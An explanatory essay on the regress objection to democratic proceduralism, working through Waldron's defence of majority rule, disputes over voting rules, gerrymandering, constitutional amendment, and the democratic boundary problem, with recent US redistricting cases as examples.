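# Disagreement about fair procedures: the regress objection to democratic proceduralism

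## What is the regress objection to settling disagreement by fair procedure?

Democratic proceduralism is a family of views in political philosophy about why a collective decision binds the people who think it wrong. Proceduralists answer that it binds them because of how the group made it, for instance by a vote in which everyone counted equally, and not because it is correct. The regress objection challenges that answer. People disagree about procedures as well as about justice, including which voting rule to use, who may vote, and what a constitution should prevent voters from deciding. Critics argue that if disagreement about justice is a reason to turn to a procedure, then disagreement about the procedure is a reason to turn to a further procedure, and so on without end.

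Much of the debate concerns the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose book *Law and Disagreement* (1999) defends majority voting in legislatures against judges' power to strike down laws. Critics focus on him because his argument relies heavily on how widely people disagree.

### Deciding without agreeing

Waldron begins from two facts, which he calls the circumstances of politics. People feel a need for a common course of action, and they disagree about what it should be. Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, thinks commentators have focused on the disagreement and neglected the need, which he considers more fundamental. The need makes the disagreement a problem. People who disagree about the meaning of *Hamlet* don't need to act together, so they can go on disagreeing.

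Waldron (2006), in *Disagreement and Response*, describes the situation as a "Battle of the Sexes" game, in which two players want different outcomes but each would rather go along with the other than act alone. Waldron illustrates the limits of that preference with John Brown, the American abolitionist, who might cooperate with his fellow citizens on many things but would risk acting alone on slavery.

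Waldron has sincere disagreement in mind. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he borrows John Rawls's idea of the "burdens of judgment", which is that some questions are so hard that conscientious people who reason well and talk freely will still reach different answers. Rawls applied this mainly to views about the good life, and Waldron extends it to rights and justice. He allows that there may be a truth about justice, but thinks it is not so evident that nobody could reasonably deny it.

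So how can such people decide anything? They might adopt the rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights. But they disagree about whether a given law violates rights, so the rule returns them to the quarrel they wanted to get out of. Waldron takes from Hobbes the requirement that a decision procedure should settle the controversy and not reignite it. Majority voting looks as if it meets this requirement. As Waldron (2014), in *Five to Four*, defines it, someone puts a yes-or-no choice to a designated set of voters, and the option that more than half of them favour wins. Nobody has to know who is right about justice in order to count hands. (The definition takes the set of voters as given, which leaves open the boundary problem of who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to take part.)

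Waldron also sees moral value in counting votes. He calls giving each vote equal weight "a way of respecting persons" (quoted in Eisgruber 2002, *Democracy and Disagreement*).

### What proceduralists claim

Proceduralism is the view that a political decision binds people because of how it was made. Fair proceduralism, the version at issue here, holds that the decision binds them because the procedure treated everyone fairly.

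But not every complaint counts against a decision. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, separates "brute" disagreement, which is any disagreement at all, from reasonable disagreement, which carries enough moral weight to defeat a claim to bind the person who disagrees. A citizen who rejects a law because it gives too much power to the fairies, or who will accept no law that fails to make him king, disagrees with the law but has no veto over it. Reasonable disagreement persists among people who argue in good faith. It is hard to say exactly which disagreements are reasonable, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

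Legitimacy is moral standing, and Estlund distinguishes two kinds. A legal system has compliance legitimacy if citizens normally have a moral duty to obey its laws, and enforcement legitimacy if the state may rightly coerce them. In a particular case, the state may rightly enforce a law that a citizen had no duty to obey. For example, a driver may do nothing wrong in running a stop sign on an empty road, while the state does nothing wrong in fining her. Authority is the power to create duties of obedience by making decisions, so it corresponds to compliance legitimacy. (Estlund uses "authority" and "legitimacy" interchangeably.) Having authority is also different from being a good system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry notes that a person can think democracy better than oligarchy or dictatorship and still deny that anyone has a duty to obey its decisions.

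Suppose now that a tennis club of forty members must set its fees before the lease on its courts falls due. Twenty-three members think that fees should rise with income. Seventeen think that everyone who plays should pay the same, as everyone does now. There are richer and poorer members on both sides, and each side believes that its own scheme is the just one. They vote, and the twenty-three win. A proceduralist may claim any of three things about the result:

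- The settlement claim: the vote ended the dispute in practice. The treasurer collects the new fees and the club keeps its courts.
- The authority claim: the vote created a duty. The seventeen now owe the new fee, although they still think it unjust.
- The justice claim: the vote made the new fee just, because a fair procedure produced it.

Waldron makes the settlement and authority claims, but not the justice claim. Weck (2011), in *Two Moral Task Accounts of Democratic Authority*, quotes him on the "constraining authority" of majority decision, which Waldron attributes to the importance of the problems that majority decision allows people to address. Waldron concedes that any procedure will sometimes betray rights, so a citizen can consistently think that a policy is wrong and that it ought to go ahead because the majority chose it.

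The three claims also need different amounts of support. Waldron lists the usual defenses of majority voting: it is efficient, it is likely to find the best answer, or it treats citizens as equals. Efficiency may be enough to support the settlement claim, but it does not explain why the seventeen owe anything, so the fair proceduralist turns to equality.

### The objection, step by step

The seventeen object to the vote itself, so the two sides are arguing about fairness again. The seventeen argue that changing the terms on which people joined should require two-thirds of the members, or twenty-seven, and they would say the same if they were proposing a change. The twenty-three answer that this rule would let fourteen members block twenty-six, and that this fails to treat members as equals.

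Someone suggests a vote on the voting rule, and the members split as before, with twenty-three for a simple majority and seventeen for two-thirds. Twenty-three votes are enough to win under the simple-majority rule but not under the two-thirds rule.

The general argument runs as follows.

1. People disagree reasonably about justice, and on some matters of justice they need a common decision.
2. If some people reasonably reject an answer, that answer cannot be what makes a decision binding on them.
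3. So no disputed answer about justice can make the common decision binding on everyone.
4. Fair proceduralists offer the fairness of the procedure as what makes it binding instead.
5. People also disagree reasonably about which procedure is fair.
6. So, by premise 2, no disputed answer about which procedure is fair can make the decision binding on everyone.
7. A further procedure for choosing the procedure does not help, because people disagree reasonably about that one too, and about the next.
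8. Therefore the fairness of a procedure cannot do what agreement on justice could not: give the decision a basis that binds everyone and that nobody reasonably rejects.

Premise 2 causes the most trouble for the proceduralist because proceduralism depends on it. Without it, there is no reason to stop arguing about justice and turn to a procedure, and the twenty-three could declare that scaled fees are fair and send out the bills.

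Examples of people quarrelling over electoral systems are not enough to support premise 5, because they show only that people disagree, and the argument needs their disagreement to be reasonable. As Estlund points out, the claim that reasonable disagreement goes this deep is partly empirical and partly moral, so no survey of opinion could establish it. In the club example, the premise seems true enough, since each side relies on a recognisable idea of fairness.

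Premise 7 is the most demanding because it covers every level. Waldron notes that, on a common view, the considerations relevant to choosing a procedure for making a constitution differ from those relevant to choosing a procedure for making policy. If so, disagreement at one level need not recur at the next. The club members might disagree bitterly about fees and the voting rule, yet all agree to let a retired founder pick the rule. But that agreement would be luck, and the proceduralist wants to explain why decisions bind even when people reach no such agreement.

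The explicit regress objection comes from Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy. In a sentence that Waldron quotes, Christiano argues that if Waldron is right, we can expect disagreement "at every stage", so anyone who needs a higher procedure to resolve each dispute will never reach the last one. Waldron had already found a similar problem when criticising Ronald Dworkin's proposal to give questions about democratic rights to whichever institution is most likely to answer them well. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron observes that a libertarian and a social democrat would pick different institutions by that test, because they disagree about which answers are good. A procedural test does not help them either, because they also disagree about procedures. Waldron calls the result "disagreement all the way down".

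His narrower complaint against Christiano is that Christiano never shows the regress to be vicious. A regress is harmless when the earlier steps don't depend on the later ones. If a sentence is true, for example, then it is also true that the sentence is true, and so on without end, but this doesn't undermine anyone's knowledge. A regress is vicious when the earlier steps get their force from the later ones. If the club's vote on fees can bind members only once a fair procedure has chosen the voting rule, and that procedure can bind them only once another has chosen it, and so on, then no vote in the club has ever bound anyone.

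### On for ever, in a circle, or to a stop

A proceduralist who is asked what justifies the voting rule can cite further procedures without end, return to a procedure already cited, or stop. Epistemologists call this Agrippa's trilemma, after the ancient sceptic, and it applies to any demand for justification.

In practice, people stop arguing about procedure because they have to decide by some deadline, such as the date a lease falls due. Critics of majority rule like to invoke the maxim that no one should be judge in his own case. Waldron replies that unless the chain of appeals is endless, some person or body has the last word, and so in effect rules on the acceptability of its own view. A club or a country therefore can't be run on an endless chain of appeals, but this doesn't explain why the body with the last word has authority.

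It would be circular to let a simple majority choose the simple-majority rule. The seventeen deny that twenty-three votes out of forty are enough to change the club's terms, and counting the same votes again gives them no reason to change their minds. In a more serious example, Waldron grants that a majority of men plausibly has no moral right to decide for the whole community whether women may vote. But he denies that using a procedure to decide its own future always privileges it.

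The remaining option is to stop the regress at some procedure, even though not everyone accepts it. The club might follow its old rulebook or accept the chairman's ruling, but some members will reject either one. Waldron admits that people often use a procedure because it is the one "we are stuck with for the time being". Where nobody has the standing to decide, as with the men and the women's vote, he describes a "legitimacy-free zone" in which one can only hope that a legitimate system somehow emerges.

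A court is no better a place to stop the regress, because judges also decide by majority vote. In *Citizens United* (2010), the United States Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down part of a campaign finance statute that the House of Representatives had passed by 240 to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 40. "Majorities, everywhere you look", Waldron remarks. Anyone who would leave the dispute to judges must still explain why a majority of them should settle it.

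The proceduralist is most open to objection at the point where she stops the regress. If she may stop at a procedure that some people reasonably reject, her opponent can ask why he may not stop one step earlier, at a view of justice that some people reasonably reject. Waldron reports that philosophers have raised this objection with him, and he gives two answers. First, people have to design a decision procedure anyway, so they must consider the reasons that bear on its design. Second, some of those reasons, such as fairness, voice and participation, arise only because people disagree, so nobody could weigh them while arguing about justice alone.

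Both answers seem right, but they show only that the question of procedure is unavoidable, not that an answer to it binds the people who reject that answer. Waldron himself writes that the members of a society need to share a theory of legitimacy for the procedure that settles their disputes, but on the same page he allows that they may well disagree about legitimacy too.

### Regress, circularity and self-refutation

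Critics often treat three different objections as one. Bellamy's *Turtles all the way down* (2016) replies to the legal scholar Cormac Mac Amhlaigh, and its title combines an old image of infinite regress with the question of whether the appeal to disagreement is "self-defeating". A theory can have either of these faults without the other.

An infinite regress leaves a justification unfinished, because each procedure depends for its standing on another that has not yet been justified. A circular argument does end, but it assumes what is in dispute, so only people who already accept the procedure can use it. The charge of self-refutation needs no chain of procedures, because the critic applies the proceduralist's own standard to proceduralism. Christiano (2000), in *Waldron on law and disagreement*, argues in this way that if there is reasonable disagreement about everything, there is reasonable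 disagreement about Waldron's account of legitimacy. Estlund develops this argument into a formal charge of inconsistency. A proceduralist who stops the regress at an established practice may still face the charge of self-refutation.

The settlement claim survives all three. The club can collect its fees under any rule the seventeen will tolerate, and whether they will tolerate a rule is a fact about them. An unfinished justification would matter only if members refused to act until someone finished it. The real danger to settlement is plain refusal, and people can refuse without a philosophical argument about regresses, as John Brown did.

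The main problem with the justice claim is circularity. If the just fee is whatever a fair vote selects, and fairness in voting is itself a question of justice, then by the same reasoning a fair vote is whatever a fair vote selects. The club can't use that definition to identify a fair vote without a standard of fairness from outside the vote, and choosing the standard by an earlier vote starts the regress. Self-refutation is less of a problem, because a person can believe that the vote was fair, and so made the fee just, without believing that justice depends on what everyone could reasonably accept.

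The authority claim is open to all three objections. It is circular whenever the only evidence of a procedure's authority is its own vote. It leads to a regress if authority has to come from a prior procedure, and it refutes itself if authority has to rest on something that nobody reasonably rejects. A proceduralist might deny either of the last two conditions. If she denies that authority has to come from a prior procedure, she must find another source of authority for the simple-majority rule, such as a principle of equality or the club's settled practice. If she denies that authority has to rest on something nobody reasonably rejects, she must explain to the seventeen why they may not deny it too and go on paying the old fee.

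## How do people disagree about voting rules, electoral districts and constitutions?

The tennis club had only two options, so its members could disagree about how many votes should be enough but not about how to count them. With three options, people who accept that everyone gets one equal ballot can still disagree about which option won.

### Three winners from the same ballots

Suppose that 21 voters must choose between A, B and C. Eight rank them A, C, B, seven rank them B, C, A, and six rank them C, B, A. Four well-known voting rules produce three different winners from these ballots.

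| Rule | Count | Winner | Idea of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the option with the most first places wins | A 8, B 7, C 6 | A | Each voter backs one option, and the largest group gets its way |
| Two-round runoff: the top two options go to a second vote | B 13, A 8 | B | Nobody wins without a majority in a final contest |
| Pairwise comparison: an option wins if it beats every other head to head | C beats A 13–8 and B 14–7 | C | No option wins if most voters would rather have a particular other one |
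| Borda count: two points for each first place and one for each second | C 27, B 20, A 16 | C | Every place on every ballot counts |

None of these rules gives anyone an extra vote, so people who agree that votes should be equal can still disagree about which rule to use. Plurality elects A, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last. The runoff elects B, although 14 voters prefer C to B, because C was eliminated in the first round. A defender of plurality can answer that only six voters wanted C most, and that a voting rule shouldn't favor an option because many people find it tolerable. A defender of pairwise comparison will reply that a majority would vote to replace either A or B with C, so neither has a good claim to be the majority's choice.

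Pairwise comparison and the Borda count agree here, but they can pick different winners. If three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A has a majority of first places, yet B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Supporters of the Borda count may think this is right, because B is nobody's last choice and two of the five voters rank A last. Supporters of majority rule will say that three voters out of five should have been enough. Pairwise comparison also sometimes produces no winner, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

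Waldron's definition of majority voting avoids these problems because it covers only yes-or-no choices, but someone then has to turn three options into a series of two-way votes. With the 21 voters, C would win in any order as long as people voted sincerely. But when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the order determines the winner, and majority voting does not justify the power this gives to whoever sets the order.

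### The same voters on different maps

Even with two parties and the same voting rule for every seat, the result can depend on where the district boundaries are. Suppose 15 Blue voters and 10 Red voters live in five districts of five voters each, and the party with more votes in a district wins its one seat.

| Map | Blue–Red voters in each district | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 3–2, 3–2, 3–2, 3–2, 3–2 | Blue 5, Red 0 |
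| Sorted | 5–0, 5–0, 5–0, 0–5, 0–5 | Blue 3, Red 2 |
| Packed | 5–0, 4–1, 2–3, 2–3, 2–3 | Red 3, Blue 2 |

Every voter has one vote and every district is the same size on all three maps, but the smaller party wins on the Packed map. Nine of the fifteen Blue voters live in two districts that Blue wins easily, and the other six are spread over three districts that Blue narrowly loses. American lawyers call concentrating voters in this way "packing", spreading them out in this way "cracking", and drawing boundaries for advantage "gerrymandering".

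The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019) concerned two real maps of this kind. In North Carolina, Republican legislators had asked for a map that would elect ten Republicans and three Democrats. One of the two Republicans in charge said, "I think electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats", and that he hadn't asked for eleven because he didn't believe it was possible. In Maryland, Democrats wanted to win a seat that a Republican had held for nearly two decades. The district had only about 10,000 residents too many, but they moved roughly 360,000 voters out and 350,000 in.

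Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, called both maps highly partisan. But he thought judges could not say how partisan was too partisan without first deciding what a fair map would be, and he listed several competing ideas of fairness.

One idea of fairness is that a map should have as many competitive districts as possible. The Even map does best by that standard, since one voter changing sides would flip any of its districts. But it leaves two-fifths of the voters with no representative from their own party, and Roberts made the same complaint: if every district is close, a small statewide lead can win nearly every seat. Another idea is that each party should have safe seats in proportion to its support. The Sorted map achieves this exactly, with 60% of the seats for 60% of the votes, but nobody there ever votes in a close election. Roberts's last suggestion was that mapmakers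 should follow traditional criteria, such as keeping towns and communities together and protecting sitting members. Those criteria sound neutral but could easily produce the Packed map if nine of the Blue voters lived in one city. Roberts noted that urban districts are often packed unintentionally, and that protecting sitting members preserves whatever balance the parties already have.

Roberts concluded that the choice between these ideas is political, and that federal courts have no authority to make it. The plaintiffs had tried to avoid the choice by appealing to the rule of one person, one vote. Roberts replied that this rule requires each representative to answer to about the same number of people, but doesn't entitle a party to seats in proportion to its votes. He was interpreting the American constitution, but Waldron's argument for majority voting also leaves the choice open. If giving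 each vote equal weight is a way of respecting persons, all three maps seem to respect the 25 voters, yet they produce three different legislatures.

Justice Elena Kagan's dissent offered a way around the disagreement. As the majority describes it, she would take a state's own criteria, rank the possible maps that meet them by how many seats each party would win, and measure how far the disputed map is from the median. Roberts objected that the gerrymanderers would write the criteria, and that nobody could say whether the limit should be 25% away from the median or 75%. Both points have some force. But people can often recognise an extreme case without agreeing on an ideal one, and a state that moves 360,000 people to correct a surplus of 10,000 looks extreme on any of Roberts's ideas of fairness except, perhaps, competitiveness.

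### When the standards conflict

Perhaps a mapmaker could satisfy everyone by meeting all the reasonable standards at once. Alexeev and Mixon (2017), in *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering*, prove that for some electorates no map can do this. They use three conditions:

- One person, one vote. The number of voters in each district lies within a fixed proportion, δ, of the average.
- Compactness. The square of a district's perimeter is at most a fixed multiple, C, of its area. This puts a floor under the district's Polsby–Popper score, which is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter. A circle scores 1, a square 0.79, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide 0.26.
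- Partisan efficiency. When the two parties have nearly equal support, the efficiency gap stays below ½ by at least some fixed amount, α.

The efficiency gap measures how unevenly a map wastes the two parties' votes. A vote is wasted if it goes to a losing candidate or to a winner who already has enough votes to win. The gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by the total number of votes. On the Even map Red wastes all ten of its votes and Blue wastes none, so the gap is 10/25, or 40%. On the Packed map Blue wastes nine votes and Red wastes one, which gives 32%. On the Sorted map Blue wastes six and Red four, which gives 8%.

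Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee, who invented the measure, suggested that a map deserves suspicion when the gap reaches 8%. An exactly proportional map would therefore attract suspicion here, and no map of these 25 voters could do better, because the gap in this example depends only on how many seats each party wins. This is partly an effect of having so few seats, but it also shows that proportionality and efficiency are different standards.

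Alexeev and Mixon set a much weaker condition than the 8% limit. The worst possible gap is ½, which occurs when one party wins every district by a tiny margin, and their condition excludes only maps that come arbitrarily close to that. They prove that however generously someone fixes δ, C and α, and however narrowly they define "nearly equal support", there is an arrangement of voters for which every map breaks at least one of the conditions.

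The proof uses a square state where the parties are thoroughly mixed. It divides the state into a grid of small squares and gives party A a tiny majority in each. A mapmaker can separate B's voters from A's only in the squares that a district's boundary cuts through. If the district keeps its shape while the grid gets finer, doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the number of squares inside the district but only doubles the number its boundary cuts. The cut squares therefore make up a shrinking share of any large, compact district, and A wins it. When A wins every district this way, B wastes all its votes, A wastes almost none, and the gap approaches ½.

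A smaller example in the paper has 64 squares, each with five A voters and four B voters. A computer rule that ignores party draws five districts, all scoring above 0.70 for compactness. A wins all five with 56% of the vote, and the efficiency gap is over 38%. The mathematicians reduced the gap to about 2% by drawing districts by hand, but their least compact district scored about 0.12, and one proposal treats scores below 0.20 as a sign of gerrymandering.

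The theorem doesn't cover every electorate. If all Blue voters lived in the west and all Red voters in the east, neat districts with a small gap would be easy to draw, and Alexeev and Mixon leave open where real states fall between that case and a perfect mixture. But clustering doesn't always help. They point to Massachusetts, where Democrats held every seat in Congress although the districts had unremarkable shapes. *Compact majority-minority districts almost never exist* (2024), a follow-up paper, reaches a similar result with a probabilistic model of where voters live, and argues that the result doesn't depend on people being spread evenly. In that model, a district where the statewide minority has a majority needs a boundary so convoluted that it splits a constant fraction of all precincts.

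This matters for the regress objection because even people who accept the same standards may have to rank them. They can use mathematics to show that equal districts, tidy shapes and a modest efficiency gap can't all be achieved at once, but not to decide which to give up.

### The American map fights of 2025 and 2026

*Rucho* left the question of fair maps to the states and Congress. American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, President Trump urged Republican states to redraw theirs early, before the 2026 elections. Texas went first, with a map meant to win Republicans five more seats. California responded with a map meant to win Democrats five more, and its voters approved it that November. According to WTOP's *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), by June 2026 Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats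 from new maps in eight states, Democrats hoped to gain up to six from new maps in two, and about two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

The Texas map led to an argument about the legislature's motives. The federal Justice Department had written to Texas objecting to the racial make-up of four districts. A lower court found that the legislature had then sorted voters by race, which the constitution forbids without a compelling reason. Three of the new districts had Black or Hispanic majorities of between 50.2% and 50.5%, and the court didn't believe this was chance. Texas replied that its officials had simply wanted more Republican seats.

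In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025), the majority let Texas use the map. It held that the lower court should have presumed that the legislature acted in good faith, and should have counted against the challengers their failure to produce an alternative map that served the state's partisan aims equally well. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that the motive in both Texas and California was "partisan advantage pure and simple". Kagan, dissenting, objected that the majority had overturned the findings of judges who had heard 23 witnesses over nine days. The Court reversed the lower court's judgment in April 2026. In *Rucho*, the Court had agreed that partisan gerrymandering is "incompatible with democratic principles", but six years later a state could defend itself against a charge of racial sorting by arguing that it had drawn its districts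 for party advantage.

The Republican maps mostly failed. The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?*, an ABC Audio report from the day after the November 2026 election, lists fifteen seats that Republicans had redrawn to win. (Missouri, the eighth Republican state, had to vote on its old map.) Democrats had held ten, Republicans had taken two, and three had no projected winner. NPR's *Republicans tried to gerrymander their way out of big congressional losses* (2026) reports an eleventh Democratic win, in a North Carolina district that Trump would have carried by nearly 12 points in 2024. Democrats also won all six seats that new maps had tilted towards them, and took control of the House.

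The "dummymander" in the title of CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* is slang for a gerrymander that ends up helping the other party. The article reported that Republicans were on track to lose every redrawn seat, which was too strong, since other outlets had called two of those seats for them. It also labels states by comparing each party's seats before and after the election, which doesn't separate the effect of the map from that of voters changing their minds. A seat count therefore can't disprove the claim, made by Florida Governor Ron DeSantis and other Republicans, that they would have done worse on the old maps.

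The example of the 25 voters shows how a map can backfire. If one Blue voter in each of three districts on the Even map switches to Red, Red has 13 votes to 12 and wins three seats, where before it had none. If one Blue voter switches in each of the three Blue districts on the Sorted map, Blue keeps its three seats with a minority of the votes. So the failure of the Republican maps in 2026 shows that mapmakers have to guess how people will vote, not that boundaries are unimportant. A party that spreads its supporters thinly to win more seats will lose more seats if the guess is wrong.

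### Constitutions

A constitution makes some rules harder to change than ordinary laws, and people disagree about how much harder it should be. Those who favour a high threshold for amendments argue that basic rules should be stable, and that a temporary majority shouldn't be able to rewrite them for its own benefit. Those who favour a low threshold reply that a high one protects existing rules whether or not they are fair. Thirty-eight of the fifty American states must ratify an amendment to the federal constitution, so thirteen can block a change that thirty-seven want.

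A constitution can require delay instead of a high threshold for amendments. In Virginia, the legislature must pass an amendment twice, with an election for the lower house in between, and the voters must then approve it. Each stage requires only a majority, but support has to last from one stage to the next. People who care about stability could disagree about whether two-thirds support on one day is better evidence of considered agreement than majority support over a year or two.

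Virginia's procedure for amending its constitution decided another of the map fights. Democrats there needed an amendment to draw new districts that could have won them up to four seats. The legislature first passed it on 31 October 2025, four days before election day, and again in 2026, and voters approved it that April. In May, the Supreme Court of Virginia threw out the result in *Scott v. McDougle*. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Constitutional* (2026), early voting had begun on 19 September, and over 1.3 million people, about 40% of those who took part, had voted before the legislature first acted. The majority held that an "election" includes the weeks of early voting, so the required election had not come between the legislature's two votes. It reasoned that the election is supposed to let people vote for or against candidates based on their positions on the amendment. The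 three dissenting judges answered that Virginia and federal law both define an election as a single day.

The regress actually occurred in this case. An argument about who should represent Virginia became an argument about districts, then about who may draw districts, then about whether the amendment was valid, and finally about the meaning of "election". At each step the parties turned to a procedure and then disagreed about it. The argument still ended, when four judges outvoted three. Axios' *Virginia Supreme Court throws out redistricting referendum results* (2026) reports that the Democratic speaker of the lower house, who had lost, said he respected the decision. He then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to suspend it, but that court refused, and Virginia kept its old districts.

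Second chambers raise a similar problem. Their defenders value a second look at legislation, or want to represent states and regions as well as individuals. Critics object that a second chamber can defeat a proposal that most legislators support. If a lower house votes 70–30 for a bill and an upper house votes 21–19 against it, the bill fails with 89 legislators in favour and 51 opposed. WTOP reports that during the redistricting fights, new maps passed the lower houses of Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland but failed in the upper houses. Each of these senates stopped a map that would have helped the party controlling it. Opponents of gerrymandering may welcome that, but a senate could use the same powers to block a law against gerrymandering.

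Entrenched rights prevent ordinary majorities from making some decisions. The usual argument for them is that a majority can't be trusted with the rights of a minority, or with the rights that make voting fair. But as Waldron points out, people disagree about rights too. In Louisiana, for example, a federal judge held in 2022 that the state's electoral map probably violated the Voting Rights Act, a 1965 law protecting racial minorities, because it lacked a second district with a Black majority. The state drew one, and other voters sued, arguing that the new map sorted people by race.

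In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), both sides appealed to equality. One side meant that Black voters should have an equal chance to elect candidates they prefer, and the other meant that the state shouldn't classify citizens by race. The second side won in the U.S. Supreme Court. Michigan Public's *U.S. Supreme Court strikes another severe blow to the Voting Rights Act* (2026) gives the vote as 6–3 and reports that experts expected fewer minority representatives at every level of government. Putting a right to equal treatment in a constitution doesn't settle which side is correct.

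*Callais* also affects maps drawn for partisan advantage. Stephanopoulos, who co-invented the efficiency gap, told Bloomberg Government (*Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling*) that states could now break up majority-minority districts for partisan reasons and be largely safe from such claims.

### Good faith and party interest

The regress objection depends on reasonable disagreement, and not all of these disagreements look reasonable. The North Carolina legislator who wanted ten Republican seats didn't claim that his map was fair. He may have sincerely thought it was better for the country, but that is a view about which politicians are best, which the elections were supposed to decide. His opponents could have drawn the opposite map for the same reason. Since he wasn't offering a rival idea of fairness, his preference gives him no more of a veto than Estlund's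 would-be king has.

By contrast, the disagreement about how to count 21 ballots is reasonable if any disagreement is, because someone could defend any of the four rules without knowing who would win. The disagreements about competitive and proportional districts, about delays and supermajorities, and about the two meanings of equality in Louisiana are similar, since most of them would continue even if everyone involved stopped caring about parties.

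Real disputes usually mix the two. One rough test is whether people would defend the same rule if it hurt them. The seventeen tennis players pass it, since they would require two-thirds for their own proposals too. American politicians did worse in 2025 and 2026, when each party fought in some states for the kind of map that it fought against in others. But they weren't all inconsistent. A Californian could think partisan maps wrong everywhere and also think it unfair for one side to give them up alone. The senators who rejected maps that favoured their own party may have done so on principle, though some may have feared losing safe seats. Dismissing an argument because of who benefits from it is also a mistake. The claim that an election begins with early voting may be right even though Virginia's Republicans gained from it.

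The critic of proceduralism doesn't need to separate sincere from partisan disagreement. To get started, the objection needs only some reasonable disagreement about procedures, and the case of the 21 voters provides that without any politicians. If the fair proceduralist dismissed every partisan complaint, she would still have to answer her remaining opponents. The distinction also matters little to the settlement claim, which any refusal to accept the procedure can defeat, sincere or not.

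This matters most for the authority claim, because there the proceduralist needs to know which objections are reasonable, and someone has to decide contested cases. In Texas, three judges heard the evidence about the legislature's motives and split two to one. The Supreme Court then split over whether the judges should have presumed that the legislature acted in good faith.

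## Who decides who may vote?

In the tennis club's disputes about fees and voting rules, both sides agreed that only the forty members could vote. Now suppose that ten non-members play there every week on guest passes. The new fees will apply to them too, and all ten oppose the fees. The fees pass by 23 to 17 if only members vote, but fail by 27 to 23 if the guests vote as well.

The club could hold a vote on whether guests may vote. But everyone knows which side the guests are on, so the 23 want to keep them out and the 17 want to let them in. The guests lose by 23 to 17 if only members vote, and win by 27 to 23 if everyone who plays at the club does. Each electorate would vote to confirm itself as the right one, and the club can't choose between the two results without first deciding who should have voted.

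This makes disagreement about the electorate harder for the proceduralist than disagreement about the voting rule. A vote on the voting rule may be circular, but it can use an electorate that both sides accept, whereas a vote on the electorate must already assume who may vote. Fair proceduralism also depends on treating everyone fairly, and the dispute is over who counts as "everyone", so the club might treat its forty members as perfect equals and still wrong the ten guests.

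### The boundary problem

Sir Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, wrote in 1956, "The people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." In 1983 the political scientist Frederick Whelan gave this difficulty its usual name, the boundary problem. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) quotes his description of it as "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically". Whelan reasons that democracy is a method for making group decisions, so the group must exist before anyone can use the method. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) points out that if a second democratic body chooses the members of the first, someone must still choose the members of the second.

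The problem concerns both who may vote within a country and where its borders lie. Beckman (2021) distinguishes these questions in the encyclopedia article *Democracy* and adds a third, whether people who aren't members of a unit may sometimes take part in its decisions. The third question applies to the guests at the tennis club.

Northern Ireland is a case where the border is in dispute. Arrhenius (2018), in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, describes the Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement that went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote in the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps in Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist might regard those boundaries as "a kind of international gerrymandering". Both could be committed democrats. An estimated 96% of Catholics and 52% of Protestants who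 voted in the North supported the agreement, so it would have passed in either community voting alone. People can act on a result without agreeing which electorate was the right one if every plausible electorate would have reached it, which is not the case in the tennis club example.

### Letting each people define itself

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that democratic theory should let each society decide who may vote. "Must we not leave it to every *populus* to define [it]self?", he asked in 1942, using the Latin word for a people. If a society excluded people because of their religion, sex or race, outsiders could disapprove of its reasons, but on his view they had no grounds for calling it undemocratic as long as the society itself accepted those reasons.

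The political scientist Robert Dahl replied that Schumpeter's account leads to absurdities. The American South excluded its black population from voting, and to that extent it was surely undemocratic. On that account, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote.

Dahl's examples count against Schumpeter's use of the word "democracy". Another problem with Schumpeter's account is that a people can't define itself until someone has said who belongs to it. If "the society" means everyone living in the South, then black Southerners were part of it, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted their exclusion. If it means the people who already had the vote, then any group that seizes the vote is a people that has defined itself. Schumpeter stops the regress only by deferring to whoever is in charge. That may be enough for the settlement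 claim, but it gives the people left out no reason to think they owe obedience.

### Including everyone affected

Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen and within 40 kilometres of the whole city. Danes had almost no influence over the choice of site. Arrhenius uses the case to support the all-affected principle, the view that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. The principle also explains why the guests might deserve a vote on the club's fees.

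But who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose Sweden had been choosing between Barsebäck and a site in the far north. The decision would harm Danes only if Sweden chose Barsebäck, so Sweden would seem to need the result of the vote before it could know whether to let Danes vote.

Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), avoids this circle by giving a vote to everyone whom the decision might possibly affect. In the passage that Song quotes, he extends this beyond the options currently on offer to "any possible question that might possibly appear on any possible ballot". Virtually everyone in the world would then have a vote on everything.

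Arrhenius thinks that the principle doesn't require this. He takes an objection of Miller's and puts numbers on it:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |

Policy 2 leaves group Y as it was, so Miller would say that it doesn't affect them and that their right to vote therefore depends on which policy wins. Arrhenius compares the policies with each other rather than with the status quo. Whichever policy wins, group Y has ten units at stake and group X has five. On this view, both groups belong in the electorate, and people who would do equally well under either policy don't.

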